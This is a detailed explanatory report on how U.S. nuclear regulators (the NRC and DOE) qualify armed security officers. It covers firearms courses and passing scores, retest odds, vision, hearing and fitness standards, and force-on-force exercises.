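If a special response team (SRT) member falls below the minimum level of competency, the contractor may give her remedial training or remove her from SRT status immediately. It must give other security police officers (SPOs) remedial training. A member who still falls short after the training loses her SRT status. She can continue as an SPO if she meets the requirements for another post.

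Part 1046 does not set out a separate process for reinstating someone who lost SRT status through poor performance, so she would presumably have to meet the entry requirements again. A member returning from a medical removal must meet the current weapons, fitness and refresher training requirements before resuming her duties.

All of these rules apply to individuals. If three of a team's most experienced members left in the same month and three newly qualified officers replaced them, every member could still meet the rules, but the team would perform worse until the new members had practiced with the others. Only an exercise with the current team would show how much worse.

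### A better-trained guard or a different occupation?

Formally, special response team (SRT) members are security police officers (SPOs) with better training. They have the legal powers and all the duties of other SPOs, and they meet the same basic running standard as SPO IIs. SPO IIs already learn small-unit tactics, and under Part 1046 they are expected to support recapture and recovery.

If attackers took over a room containing plutonium and officers surrounded the building, an SPO II could hold a position outside and stop the attackers from leaving. An SRT member could do the same job, perhaps a little better.

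If the commander decides to retake the room, the officers have to assault a position that the attackers are now defending. They may need to open a barricaded door, enter together and avoid shooting each other or damaging the material. Four SPO IIs who were excellent shots would still be poorly prepared for this if they had never practiced it as a team.

Special response team members are guards, but their recapture work is a different occupation from that of other officers. The 2013 doctrine probably widened the gap, because under it most officers trained to hold prepared positions, while the response teams still had to learn to retake them.

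Some sites divide the work similarly during less extreme incidents. Training slides from Hanford Patrol, the guard force at a DOE site in Washington State, describe a typical crowd-control deployment of 15 people in three teams. SPOs staff two of the teams, which make arrests and use less-lethal weapons. SRT members staff the third, which watches over the others and responds to lethal threats such as gunfire.

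If a site's plan calls for retaking a room and too few SRT members are on shift, the site cannot safely substitute SPO IIs, however good they are at their own jobs.

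## Firearms qualification: courses of fire and passing scores

Armed officers at nuclear power plants and DOE sites must pass shooting tests with the weapons they carry, and must keep passing them while they hold the job. Each test uses a course of fire, a fixed sequence of shots with set distances, positions and time limits. Because officers all shoot the same sequence, an instructor can compare their scores with each other and with the minimum passing score.

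### How a course of fire works

Appendix H to the NRC's security regulations, which FindLaw reproduces, contains complete courses for Category I fuel facilities. In the daytime handgun course, an officer fires 60 rounds at a paper target printed with a black human silhouette. She starts three yards away and finishes at 50:

| Distance | Rounds | What the officer does |
|---|---|---|
| 3 yards | 6 | Draws and fires two rounds in three seconds, three times |
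| 7 yards | 12 | Fires at the body and head, then uses only her weaker hand |
| 10 yards | 12 | Fires in pairs, with one reload |
| 15 yards | 12 | Fires standing and kneeling, with one reload |
| 25 yards | 12 | Fires from both sides of a barricade, then lying down |
| 50 yards | 6 | Fires two rounds each standing, kneeling and lying down |

An officer needs 70 percent to pass. If all 60 rounds carry equal points, the 42 fired from 15 yards or closer are worth exactly 70 percent of the total. An officer with a perfect score at those distances could therefore miss all 18 shots from 25 and 50 yards and still pass. Few people shoot like that, but the example shows why an instructor should check where an officer lost points as well as the total score.

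The daytime rifle course is shorter. With a rifle smaller than .30 caliber, the officer fires 22 rounds, all from 50 yards or closer. An officer using a rifle of .30 caliber or larger fires eight more rounds, including four from 100 yards.

Officers must shoot the night course in real darkness, not in simulated darkness during the day. The light on the target is 0.2 footcandles (about 2 lux), several times brighter than a full moon. The time limits are much longer than in daylight. From 25 yards in daylight, an officer standing with a rifle has five seconds for her first two shots and three seconds for each later pair. At night she has 45 seconds for five shots from the same distance. Passing the night rifle course shows that she can hit a still target in poor light when she has time to aim.

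### Tests at power plants

The rule for power plants, Section VI of Appendix B, requires three kinds of shooting test every year. The eCFR text in force sets these minimum scores:

| Annual course | Handgun | Shotgun | Semiautomatic rifle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daylight | 70% | 70% | 80% |
| Night | 70% | 70% | 80% |
| Tactical | 80% | 80% | 80% |

Officers must requalify on every weapon they are assigned. The rifle scores also apply to "enhanced weapons", the heavier arms that a plant may have only with special NRC authority. The NRC's pending proposal also covers training, but plants must still meet these figures.

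The regulation sets the passing scores but not the day and night courses, for which a plant must use standards from a law enforcement course or a nationally recognized equivalent. Two plants could therefore require the same 80 percent on rifle courses of different difficulty, and the pass mark alone would not show which force shot better.

Regulatory Guide 5.75 also covers the design of these tests. The current version is the NRC's March 2021 revision of the 2009 original.

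One example course in the NRC guide has 60 rounds worth up to five points each, for a maximum of 300. An officer would need 210 points (70 percent) with a handgun or 240 (80 percent) with a rifle. With a handgun, 42 perfect shots and 18 complete misses would be enough to pass. If hits away from the center earned only three points, an officer who landed all 60 rounds there would score 180 and fail, despite hitting the silhouette every time. A 70 percent score is therefore not the same as a 70 percent hit rate.

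For rifles, the guide suggests distances between 25 and 200 yards, or as far as the range allows and the site's defense requires. A plant with a short range can use smaller targets. For example, a half-size target at 50 yards represents a full-size one at 100. This reproduces how small a distant person looks, but wind and gravity have less time to move the bullet.

The guide also recommends realistic targets. Someone running across an officer's view presents only a side profile, so the NRC suggests folding back the edges of the standard silhouette until its torso is no more than 12 inches wide. Otherwise, the officer could get credit for a shot that would have missed a real person.

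#### The tactical course

The tactical course should come closest to an officer's real duties. The regulation requires the plant to describe the site conditions that the course represents, such as lighting, elevation and fields of fire. Under the NRC guide, the plant should build rough copies of its defensive positions at the range and include these tasks:

- shooting after running or other physical effort
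- using cover against several targets, some of them moving
- telling threats from people she must not shoot
- switching between weapons and dealing with a simulated stoppage
- shooting and reloading in a gas mask
- shooting with the weaker hand

In the guide's scoring example, a course has 25 targets worth four points each. An officer must hit at least 20 and finish within the plant's time limit. The guide recommends one combined score for all the weapons an officer uses, so good rifle shooting can make up for poor handgun shooting. Separate day and night tests with each weapon limit how much one can offset the other.

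The NRC acknowledges that judging whether an officer used cover properly on the tactical course is subjective, and suggests that plants find a way to deduct points for mistakes. Two instructors would probably agree on how many targets an officer hit much more often than on how well the officer used cover.

The guide recommends at least one instructor per shooter for safety. It also recommends that instructors interfere as little as possible, because an officer who needs prompting on the range has not shown that she can perform without it.

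#### Practice, instructors and failed tests

Between annual shooting tests, officers take part in range sessions about every four months. The regulation does not require a score at these sessions, so an attendance record doesn't show how well an officer shot. Up to 18 months can pass between an officer's annual shooting tests, as with the written exam.

The NRC guide allows a plant to replace one of the three yearly live-fire sessions with a simulator that uses real firearms modified to use laser equipment or marking cartridges. Officers should fire live ammunition in the other two. Simulators are good for practicing decisions, such as whether a person on a screen is a threat, but the guide does not allow them for qualification because they lack the recoil, noise and blast of live fire.

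A firearms instructor's certificate must name the types of weapon the instructor can teach. Instructors must recertify at least every three years, or more often if the certifying body requires it.

An officer who fails must stay off armed duty until she qualifies. Under the guide, the plant may give her remedial training, typically one-on-one instruction that starts without ammunition and ends with another test. Section VI of the federal rule sets no limit on attempts, but a plant can set one in its own training plan.

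### The older shotgun course

The shotgun test for companies other than power plants, in Section IV of Appendix B (reproduced by FindLaw), has a lower pass mark and an unusual way of counting hits. An officer fires four shells from the hip at 15 yards and four from the shoulder at 25 yards, with ten seconds at each distance to shoot at four separate targets. Category I facilities must also use the shotgun courses in Appendix H, which have a 70 percent minimum.

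The officer fires eight shells of nine pellets each, for a total of 72 pellets. She passes if at least half of them, 36, land inside the black silhouettes.

If an officer puts all nine pellets into each of four targets and misses the other four, she scores 36 (4 × 9) and passes. An officer who puts four pellets into each of the eight targets scores only 32 (8 × 4) and fails.

Counting pellets rewards a tight, well-centered shot, which is more likely to stop someone. But the score does not include the number of targets, which also matters when judging how many attackers an officer could hit.

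The guide for power plants uses a similar example with 72 possible points. At the 70 percent minimum, an officer would need to put at least 51 pellets in the silhouette, which would take at least six of her eight shells. This test is considerably stricter, although she could still pass with two complete misses.

### DOE's tests and retests

DOE tests its officers more often. Under 10 CFR Part 1046, security police officers must meet the standard for their weapons every six months, in both daylight and reduced light. They can test up to 30 days before or after the six-month date, which is counted from their previous qualification, so the longest normal gap is about seven months.

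Part 1046 requires each qualification course to have a time limit, a maximum amount of ammunition and a minimum percentage score. It does not set that percentage, whereas the NRC sets minimums of 70 and 80 percent. DOE (2024) publishes the approved courses in a technical standard, *Firearms Qualifications for Department of Energy (DOE) Protective Forces*.

Officers take a different test, called a proficiency demonstration, for weapons that stay at a particular post or need a crew. The officer or crew must load, operate, fire and clear the weapon safely and accurately within a time limit, but nobody has to score the target. A pass is therefore weaker evidence of marksmanship than a score on a normal qualification course.

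At least one of an officer's two yearly qualifications must use the type of weapon the officer carries on duty, with ammunition similar in trajectory and recoil to duty ammunition. The regulation also sets conditions for using simulators in qualification tests, including that they register hits about as accurately as the real weapon would make them. The NRC's guide, however, rules out using simulators for qualification.

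#### What happens when an officer fails

An officer gets two attempts to qualify in each six-month period. Before each one, the person running the range must make clear that it is a qualification attempt, and from then on it counts. This prevents an instructor from favoring a friend by treating a poor score as practice.

A security police officer who fails both attempts with her assigned weapon loses her authority to carry firearms and make arrests and enters remedial training, which covers basic weapon handling, safety, and her individual weaknesses. She then gets two more attempts. If she fails both, she loses her status as a security police officer.

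An officer who needs remedial training with the same type of weapon in three consecutive periods must give up duties that require that weapon. If the weapon is a primary one, such as her rifle or handgun, she loses her SPO status. She can seek reinstatement but must pay for the training and for a certified instructor to confirm that she can meet the standard.

DOE has nearly identical requirements for the guards of the Strategic Petroleum Reserve, the government's emergency oil stockpile. Under the rule, as reproduced by FindLaw, guards are tested every six months and get two attempts to pass. Those who fail both get remedial training and two more attempts.

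Retests make a large difference to who passes. Suppose an officer has a 60 percent chance of passing any one attempt. Her chance of failing twice is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, so she has an 84 percent chance of passing at least once in two attempts. This table extends the calculation to four attempts and to other officers:

| Chance on one attempt | Chance within two attempts | Chance within four attempts |
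|---|---|---|
| 30% | 51% | 76% |
| 60% | 84% | 97% |
| 90% | 99% | More than 99.9% |

These figures assume that attempts are independent and that remedial training doesn't help, and neither assumption is quite right. An officer who failed because her sights were out of line or she was ill will probably fail again an hour later, so two attempts would help less than the table suggests. But good remedial training should improve her chances on the third and fourth attempts.

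Retests are reasonable because a competent officer can fail on a bad day, but they also give a weak officer another chance to pass by luck. On a hypothetical course of 60 equally difficult shots with a passing score of 42 hits, an officer who would hit 65 percent of such shots in the long run would pass about one attempt in four. With two independent attempts, the officer's chance of passing at least once rises to about 44 percent.

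Knowing which attempt an officer passed on is therefore useful. If half the officers in a force had a 90 percent chance of passing each attempt and the other half had a 60 percent chance, the weaker half would make up 40 percent of those who passed the first time and 73 percent of those who failed once and then passed. Part 1046 requires a record for each officer who tries to qualify, so a DOE site should be able to identify struggling officers before they fail four times.

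The limit on repeated remedial training affects only the weakest shooters. An officer with a 60 percent chance of passing each attempt has a 16 percent chance of needing remedial training in any period, and about a 0.4 percent chance of needing it in three given consecutive periods.

Faiver's *Project Justification Statement (PJS) for the Proposed Standard for Firearms Qualification* describes DOE's courses as "only one segment" of a wider program of firearms safety, training and qualification, and DOE doesn't treat them as a complete measure of ability.

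### Would an officer who passed hit an attacker?

A passing score shows that an officer shot well enough on a particular day, on a particular course. To conclude that she would hit an attacker, a site also has to assume that:

1. The attacker would be at a distance she had practiced.
2. The light would be similar to the light in her test.
3. The attacker would be no harder to hit than her targets, even while moving.
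4. She would shoot about as well with someone shooting back.
5. She would still have the skill she had on the day of the test.

Little public data exists on how nuclear guards shoot in real attacks, so the best available evidence comes from police. It suggests that shooting on a range is very different from shooting at a person who may shoot back.

New York City police officers' average hit rate between 1998 and 2006 was 18 percent in gunfights and 30 percent when the other person did not fire, according to the RAND study *Evaluation of the New York City Police Department Firearm Training and Firearm-Discharge Review Process* (Rostker, Hanser, Hix and colleagues, 2008).

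*Hitting (or Missing) the Mark* (Donner and Popovich, 2019) covers 149 shootings in Dallas over 15 years, each by a single officer. About 35 percent of the officers' rounds hit. In nearly half of the shootings, the officer missed with every shot.

These are low rates for people who have to pass regular shooting tests, but they should not be used as estimates for nuclear guards. Police shootings often start suddenly, at close range, with an officer standing in the open and holding a handgun. A guard in a hardened position may have a rifle, a rest for it, protection from bullets and some warning from an alarm, all of which should help her shoot better. But she might also face several trained attackers with automatic weapons and explosives, which few police officers ever do. I think her hit rate would probably be higher than the rates in the police studies, but those studies can't show by how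 much.

#### Distance, light and movement

Distance is the easiest of these assumptions to check, because a site can measure the distances at which its officers would have to shoot and compare them with those in the course. A handgun score, or a rifle score earned mostly at 25 yards, is weak evidence of how well an officer would make a long rifle shot.

Accuracy at very short distances is also a poor way to distinguish trained shooters from untrained ones. *The Real Risks During Deadly Police Shootouts* (Lewinski et al., 2015) reports a handgun test of 247 volunteers. Between 3 and 15 feet, people who had completed police firearms training were only about 10 percent more accurate than novices. This is a reason not to put too much weight on the first few yards of a handgun course. The result does not apply to rifles at 100 yards, where technique matters much more.

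The assumption about light is better supported at nuclear sites than in many other jobs, because both agencies require tests in poor light. The NRC guide recommends matching the range to the conditions a plant expects if it loses its lighting. The guide requires qualification only with the primary sight and only familiarization training with the others, so a site still has to check that officers have enough practice with the sights and lights they would use.

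The courses are weaker on movement, since Appendix H allows all their targets to be stationary. For power plants, the guide recommends but does not require moving targets in the tactical course if officers would have to shoot at moving attackers. Hitting a moving paper target is better evidence that an officer could hit an attacker than hitting a still one. But it is easier than hitting a real attacker, because the target follows a track that the range staff chose, while a person can stop, turn or take cover.

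#### Shooting at someone who shoots back

In New York, the hit rate was 12 percentage points lower in gunfights than when the other person did not fire. Return fire probably explains part of the difference. But the gunfights may also have happened at longer distances, in worse light or against people behind cover, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference return fire explains.

In *Effects of Anxiety on Handgun Shooting Behavior of Police Officers*, Nieuwenhuys and Oudejans (2010) had seven police officers do the same handgun exercise twice. Their opponent was harmless the first way it was run, and in the second version he sometimes fired back with colored soap cartridges, which hurt but don't seriously injure. The officers were less accurate in the second version, shot faster, made themselves smaller and kept their eyes closed for longer.

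Seven people is a very small sample, but the finding has held up in other experiments by the same researchers. In *Reality-Based Practice Under Pressure Improves Handgun Shooting Performance of Police Officers*, Oudejans (2008) compared nine officers who practiced against an opponent who fired back with eight who practiced on cardboard targets. Before training, both groups shot worse against the opponent than at cardboard. After three one-hour sessions, the officers who had practiced against an opponent no longer shot worse against one, while the cardboard group's performance still dropped as much as before.

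The cardboard group also had extra practice, but it did not protect them from the effects of pressure. If the same is true of guards, a site could raise its officers' range scores without making them much better at shooting under fire.

The trials are limited because the officers used handguns at short range and expected nothing worse than a painful hit. A guard behind bullet-resistant material may feel safer than they did, or much more afraid because the bullets are real. The NRC requires training in shooting under stress, and its guide suggests creating that stress with running, loud noise and time pressure. These are worth practicing, but none is quite the same as facing an opponent who can hit the shooter.

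#### How long the skill lasts

Both agencies treat shooting as a skill that fades. The NRC guide calls live-fire proficiency "perishable" and gives this as the reason for range sessions every four months. DOE tests every six months. Neither the guide nor DOE's regulation gives data on how quickly guards lose accuracy, so the different schedules may be based more on judgment and cost than on measurement.

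In *Training with Anxiety*, Nieuwenhuys and Oudejans (2011) tested 27 police officers before training, soon after, and four months later. The officers who had practiced against an opponent who fired back still kept their accuracy under pressure at the final test. Four months is also the NRC's usual interval between range sessions, but the study did not test longer gaps or rifles.

Sites could themselves measure how much shooting skill officers lose between scheduled tests. Under Part 1046, an officer may have to shoot a qualification course during an inspection, and a failure counts as the officer's first failed attempt. The NRC can also ask a power plant officer to demonstrate the skills the job requires. If inspectors chose officers at random and gave them no time to practice, the officers' scores would show how well the force could shoot on an ordinary working day. Comparing those scores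 with the same officers' last scheduled tests would show how much skill they had lost.

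## Physical fitness and medical standards

In an attack, an officer may have to reach her position quickly, see and hear what is happening around her, and keep working under physical strain. A shooting score is weak evidence of these abilities, so the NRC and DOE also set medical and fitness standards.

These standards cover medical clearance, general fitness and task ability. Medical clearance is a physician's finding that an officer is healthy enough to do her job, or to take a fitness test, without undue danger to herself or others. General fitness is her strength, speed and endurance, whatever her job. Task ability is whether she can do the physical work of her own post. An officer might have medical clearance and run a fast mile but be unable to climb a ladder in body armor.

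| | Medical clearance | General fitness | Task ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| NRC: armed power plant officers | Yearly examination and a physician's certificate | Strength, endurance and agility, as far as the job needs them | A yearly test that the plant designs to simulate its own conditions |
| DOE: fixed-post officers | Yearly examination | An assessment twice a year, with no pass mark | A yearly demonstration of shooting positions, self-defense and arrests |
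| DOE: basic and advanced readiness officers | Yearly examination | The same assessment, plus timed runs for some officers each year | The same demonstration, plus any tasks the site adds |

### Eyesight, hearing and health

At power plants, a licensed health professional examines everyone with security duties, armed or not, and a licensed physician makes the final decision. FindLaw reproduces the limits, which are in Section VI of Appendix B. DOE's limits for security police officers (SPOs) are in Part 1046 of the Code of Federal Regulations:

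| | NRC: power plants | DOE: armed officers |
|---|---|---|
| Distance vision, with glasses if needed | 20/30 in the better eye, 20/40 in the other | 20/25 in the better eye, 20/40 in the other |
| Near vision, with glasses if needed | 20/40 in the better eye | 20/25 in the better eye, 20/40 in the other |
| Field of vision | 70 degrees in each eye | 70 degrees in each eye, 140 in total |
| Color vision | Red, green and yellow | Red, green and yellow |
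| Depth perception | No separate limit | Must be able to judge distances |
| Average hearing loss | No more than 30 decibels in the better ear | No more than 30 decibels |
| Difference between the ears | No limit | No more than 15 decibels |
| Hearing aids | Allowed | Allowed in one ear only |

An officer with 20/30 vision must stand 20 feet from an eye chart to read what a person with normal sight can read from 30 feet. The NRC disqualifies anyone who has lost the sight of one eye or has glaucoma that treatment does not control.

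Both agencies limit an officer's average hearing loss to 30 decibels across three frequencies that matter for speech (500, 1,000 and 2,000 hertz), and neither allows a loss of more than 40 decibels at any one of them. An officer with losses of 10, 10 and 45 decibels would therefore fail, even though the average is only about 22.

The most important difference between the two sets of limits is how they treat the weaker ear. The NRC's limit applies only to the better ear, so an officer who is deaf in one ear could meet it, although the physician might still find her unable to do the job. DOE limits the difference between the ears because people locate a sound by comparing what each ear hears. When commenters questioned this limit, DOE replied that the ability to locate sounds is critically important for emergency responders. A power plant officer needs it just as much to tell where gunfire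 is coming from.

DOE is also more specific about other conditions. Its officers need at least 90 percent of the lung function predicted for them. They have an electrocardiogram (a recording of the heart's electrical activity) when they are hired and every year from age 40. From age 50, they also have one during exercise every other year. A psychologist interviews them every year, and they take a written personality test every three years.

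The NRC's rule for power plants leaves more to the physician's judgment. An officer may not have a medical condition that could interfere with her duties unless she provides medical evidence that treatment can control it.

The NRC's June 2026 proposal would remove the numerical vision and hearing limits for officers at power plants but keep the physical examination. Plants must still apply the limits while the proposal is pending. Under the proposal, physicians could judge each officer against the officer's duties, which might keep a good officer from being disqualified for narrowly missing a limit. But two physicians could reach opposite decisions about officers with the same eyesight.

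### The fitness test at power plants

Before an armed officer takes a fitness test, a physician must certify in writing that the examination found no medical condition that would prevent her from taking part or from meeting the physical demands of her duties. The certificate covers only medical conditions, so a physician could sign it for an officer who is healthy but badly out of shape.

The officer must then pass a practical test before her first armed assignment and again every year, although the NRC's scheduling window allows up to 18 months between tests. Under the text that FindLaw reproduces, the test must show that she has the strength, endurance and agility her duties require. It must account for exertion, stress and the weather, and simulate her working conditions.

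The regulation sets no distance, weight or time, so two plants can lawfully use very different tests, each matched to its own officers' duties. A plant whose responders might have to cross a large site and climb several flights of stairs could time them on a run and a stair climb in full gear. A plant whose responders start close to their positions could have them sprint a short distance and drag a heavy object.

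Each plant must describe its fitness test in its training and qualification plan, which the NRC approves. That approval is an important check because replacing officers who fail would be expensive, so an employer has a reason to choose a time limit that its slowest officers can meet.

This freedom also makes forces hard to compare. If 95 percent of officers passed at one plant and 85 percent at another, the plant with the lower rate might simply have the harder test.

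Fuel facilities and other licensees follow an older rule in Section I of Appendix B. Their officers must complete a practical exercise program within a set time. Licensees must consider the demands of the job when they design the program, but the section does not require them to simulate site conditions.

The NRC proposal would bring power plants closer to that older rule. It would keep the physician's certificate, the fitness test and yearly requalification, but drop the requirement that the test simulate site conditions. A plant could replace an obstacle course that copies its own stairs and ladders with a more generic test, as long as the new test still showed that officers had the strength, endurance and agility the job requires. Drills and exercises would still have to simulate site conditions, so a plant might discover during one that an officer can't keep up, but drills don't usually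 measure each officer's physical ability separately.

The NRC has also proposed relaxing the separate fitness rules for Category I facilities to match its approach to power plants. Facilities that already comply could keep their current programs.

### DOE's three readiness standards

DOE, by contrast, sets distances and times that apply at every site. The Code of Federal Regulations contains three standards:

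| Standard | Who must meet it | Run | 40-yard dash, starting face down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed post | All SPOs | None | None |
| Basic readiness | SPOs with mobile defensive duties | Half a mile in 4 minutes 40 seconds | 8.5 seconds |
| Advanced readiness | SPOs whose posts normally require extensive tactical movement on foot, and special response team members | One mile in 8 minutes 30 seconds | 8.0 seconds |

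To meet the fixed post standard, an officer must show that she can get into and out of standing, kneeling, prone and barricade shooting positions. She must also show that she can use the site's weapons, defend herself without a weapon, and arrest and handcuff a suspect. Each site designs its own test of these skills and submits it to a federal official for approval. An officer can complete the parts on different days, for example by demonstrating the shooting positions during a firearms test.

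Officers at the two higher standards must also meet the fixed post standard. They do the run and the dash on the same day, which DOE regards as a sign of overall conditioning. A site can add tests for its own essential tasks, and the NNSA can set tougher standards at weapons sites.

The times are not especially fast. The basic standard requires a pace of 9 minutes 20 seconds per mile for only half a mile. Many people who jog regularly could manage either run, though getting up from the ground and sprinting is harder on an older body.

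### Most officers do not run every year

New SPOs must pass the most demanding test used at their site, even if they will work at a less demanding post. After that, most basic and advanced officers can keep their status for years without taking a timed running test.

Each year, the site's physician decides whether an officer is healthy enough to attempt the run and, separately, whether she has a "reasonable expectation" of passing it, judging by her examination, medical history, past times and latest fitness assessments. If both answers are yes, the officer has met the running standard for the year. If the physician doubts that the officer could pass and the site's medical director agrees, the officer can ask to take the test. She loses the duties that depend on the standard if she declines or fails.

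DOE checks these predictions by testing a random 10 percent of officers in the two categories each year. The employer must keep the names secret from the officers and the physicians until the physicians have made their decisions. Otherwise, a physician who knew that an officer was about to run might judge her more carefully than the others.

At least 90 percent of the officers tested in each category must pass on their first attempt. If fewer do, the site must test everyone in the category for at least a year and continue until 95 percent pass.

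A site with 200 basic readiness officers would test 20 of them, and a third failure would trigger testing for everyone. If a fifth of the officers whom physicians had approved could no longer meet the required time, there would still be about a one in five chance of two or fewer failures, which wouldn't trigger full testing. The sample would therefore probably reveal a serious decline within a year or two, but it can't show which untested officers are unfit.

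An individual officer can also go years without being selected. If she has a 10 percent chance of selection each year, the chance that she is never picked is 59 percent over five years (0.9⁵) and 35 percent over ten. Her record would show that she met the advanced standard every year, even though she might not have run the mile in a decade.

The twice-yearly assessments make this less worrying, but they don't have to include any running, and the regulation suggests a walking test as one method. After commenters asked for guideline values for aerobic capacity, DOE added them in METs (one MET is roughly the energy a person uses sitting still). A capacity of at least 12 METs is a positive sign that an officer can meet the mile standard, and at least 7 METs is a positive sign for the half mile.

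The value for the half mile looks too low. A widely used formula for energy use in running gives about 11.8 METs for the mile at the slowest passing pace, close to DOE's figure, and about 10.9 for the half mile. People can exceed their aerobic capacity for a few minutes, so an officer somewhat below 10.9 could still pass, but one with a capacity of 7 would have little chance. The regulation rightly advises physicians not to rely on this number alone.

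### Retests and removal

An officer selected for the test can make up to five attempts within 30 days, compared with two on a firearms test. After a failed attempt, she cannot perform duties that depend on the standard until she passes. If she fails every attempt for reasons other than illness or injury, her employer must offer up to 30 days of remedial training. She then has seven days to make one final attempt.

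An officer who fails the fitness standard again permanently loses the duties that require it, but may be able to move to a post with a lower standard. An officer who needs remedial training three years in a row is not offered it a fourth time.

Nobody can waive the running standards, but a physician can certify that an officer needs more time to meet them because of an injury or a temporary illness. The extension is normally up to six months and never more than a year in total, and officers cannot get one for poor fitness.

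### The dispute over timed runs

A timed run has advantages as a job requirement. It is cheap, everyone runs the same distance, and a supervisor can't easily pass a friend who finishes 30 seconds late. Officers may also have to move quickly on foot in an attack, even if their site expects them to drive. When several commenters asked for different running requirements, DOE replied that it still needed to see officers get up from the ground and run a set distance in a set time, but it invited suggestions for other standards.

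The test leaves out some of what makes that movement difficult. Part 1046 does not require officers to wear armor or carry a rifle when they run. It lists going from rest to near-maximum effort without warming up as an essential function of basic readiness officers, yet it requires them to warm up before the test. The warm-up is a sensible precaution against injury, but it means the test doesn't show whether an officer can perform that function.

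#### Fixed positions and age

A running test is hardest to justify for officers who fight from prepared positions. The Department of Energy's *Protective Force Personnel Medical, Physical Readiness, Training, and Access Authorization Standards* (2012), the proposal that led to the current rule, left running out of its new fixed post standard. But it kept the old running times for all other officers, including those who would mostly respond by vehicle, even though DOE had come to rely less on running.

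The required running times are the same at every age, although running speed usually declines as people get older. A single standard makes sense for a task that has to be done in a certain time, because the time available during an attack does not depend on the officer's age. But it conflicts with DOE's aim of keeping experienced officers, unless a site has enough fixed posts for them.

#### Injuries

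DOE estimated that its 2013 changes would cut officers' exposure to injury in qualification runs by 90 percent, because 10 percent of officers would be tested instead of all of them. The figure does not measure actual injuries, and officers can still get hurt in the year-round training they must do to meet the standard. If approved training or testing leaves an officer medically unable to work as an SPO, her employer must generally maintain her base pay for up to a year, minus any other compensation for lost earnings.

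Some commenters worried that officers would neglect their fitness if only a few had to run. DOE stressed in response that officers must be able to meet the standard year-round. This makes the duty clear but gives officers who dislike running little more reason to practice.

#### Disability law

The Americans with Disabilities Act lets an employer require people to perform the essential functions of a job, but the employer must make reasonable accommodations unless they would cause undue hardship. The employer can also exclude anyone who would pose a direct threat to themselves or others. In its 2013 rule, DOE explained that the law does not allow blanket exclusions based on a medical condition, so physicians must evaluate officers case by case. An officer who loses medical certification can ask for a review by an independent physician and then appeal to DOE's Office of Hearings and Appeals.

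Some of DOE's medical limits still resemble blanket exclusions. For example, an SPO may not have a diagnosed breathing problem that needs ongoing medication such as a bronchodilator, a drug that opens the airways. An officer who takes such medication for mild asthma might run the mile a minute faster than required and still not meet the medical standard. The regulation also requires reasonable accommodation, but it does not explain how the two provisions apply together in such a case.

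#### Sex discrimination law

DOE requires men and women to meet the same running times. Because women run more slowly on average, this may exclude a larger share of them. Under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, if a test excludes women at a substantially higher rate, the employer must be able to show that it is job-related and consistent with business necessity. Title VII also generally bars different cutoff scores for men and women, so DOE could not easily fix the disparity by giving women more time.

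The strength of a legal defense therefore depends partly on evidence that an officer who runs a mile in 8 minutes 30 seconds can do the job and one who takes 9 minutes cannot. In its reply to commenters, DOE gave a reason for testing running but not for choosing those particular times.

DOE wrote that random testing would validate its new evaluation program. But that testing only checks whether physicians can predict which officers will pass the run. Even if every prediction were correct, the run could still be a poor measure of who can do the job.

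A site could test whether the standard running times match what its own plan requires. For example, a plan might give an officer 90 seconds to reach a position 300 yards away. At the slowest passing pace for the half mile, the officer would take about 95 seconds, and at the slowest passing pace for the mile, about 87. The officer would probably run faster over such a short distance, but armor, stairs and ice would slow the run. If the site timed a group of officers on both the standard run and the real route in full gear, it could work out what running time the job requires there, or whether it should test officers on the route instead.

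## Tactical drills and force-on-force exercises

Officers who have each passed individual tests of fitness, shooting and knowledge of the rules can still fail as a team. For example, an alarm station operator might name the wrong door over the radio. Two officers might then reply at once, so that a third doesn't hear the correction, while a fourth holds her fire because she can't tell whether the person between two buildings is a colleague. To test their coordination, the plant has to make them work together under pressure.

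Recent inspection results suggest that this gap is real. According to the NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors*, inspectors completed the security training procedure 27 times at power plants in 2025 and made no findings. They completed the procedure for force-on-force exercises, in which a mock adversary team attacks the plant, 18 times and made five findings. The comparison is rough because the two procedures didn't cover all the same plants that year.

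In a background paper attached to King's February 2026 proposal, the NRC staff similarly wrote that exercises keep revealing weaknesses that are hard to see in security plans, even at plants that have already been through several. For example, after watching exercises, inspectors have advised plants on how officers should move and identify targets to avoid shooting each other.

### Four kinds of practice and testing

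| | What happens | Who runs it | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tabletop | Staff talk through an attack and their response, using a map or model | The plant, or NRC inspectors preparing for an exercise | No set interval |
| Tactical response drill | Officers practice part of the site's defense, sometimes without mock attackers | The plant | Every quarter, for each person with a response role |
| Annual force-on-force exercise | Officers defend the plant against a mock adversary team | The plant | Every year, for each person with a response role |
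| NRC evaluation | Inspectors assess the defense during a force-on-force exercise | Currently the NRC | At least every three years at each plant |

The quarterly and annual frequencies come from Section VI of Appendix B, which FindLaw reproduces. Both are still in force, but the NRC's June 2026 proposal would make drills less frequent.

The requirement covers everyone with a response role on every shift, so a plant can't meet it by exercising only its best shift. A plant that took its five shifts one at a time would need at least 20 drills and five exercises a year.

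The rule sets no maximum gap between quarterly drills. If a plant counts by calendar quarter, an officer could take part in the first week of January and then not again until the last week of June. Annual exercises, like the other annual requirements, can be up to 18 months apart.

Under the NRC guide on training, each tactical drill should cover at least one main element of the site's defense, such as the timing of officers' deployment, while each force-on-force exercise should cover all of them. At least one exercise a year should also involve plant operators, emergency staff or local police, but the others can involve only the security force.

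Officers must take part as defenders to get credit. The guide recommends that officers qualified for several positions rotate through them. For example, an officer might lead the response team in a spring drill, run the alarm station in a summer drill and serve as an armed responder in the annual exercise.

Under the guide, an officer who misses the annual exercise because of illness, family leave or military deployment can make it up with a smaller exercise that tests part of the defense, or with 40 hours of on-the-job training. The second option seems generous, because the training covers tactics and communications but doesn't have to include an opponent.

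### How an NRC exercise works

Section 170D of the Atomic Energy Act, which Congress added in 2005, requires the NRC to evaluate security at least every three years at the facilities it selects. The evaluations must include force-on-force exercises that simulate the design basis threat "to the maximum extent practicable". The NRC must also deal with any conflict of interest that could influence the result.

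#### Target and scenario

In the NRC's program in 2025, inspectors first spent a week at the plant touring the site, studying the number and positions of the defenders, and running tabletop drills on a model of the plant. Active-duty members of the U.S. Special Operations Command helped them design attacks to test possible weaknesses.

Each attack has a target set, the smallest combination of equipment and operator actions whose loss would probably cause serious damage to the reactor core or expose the spent fuel. If either of two pumps could keep the fuel cool, the two together would form a target set, and officers would prevent the damage by saving either one.

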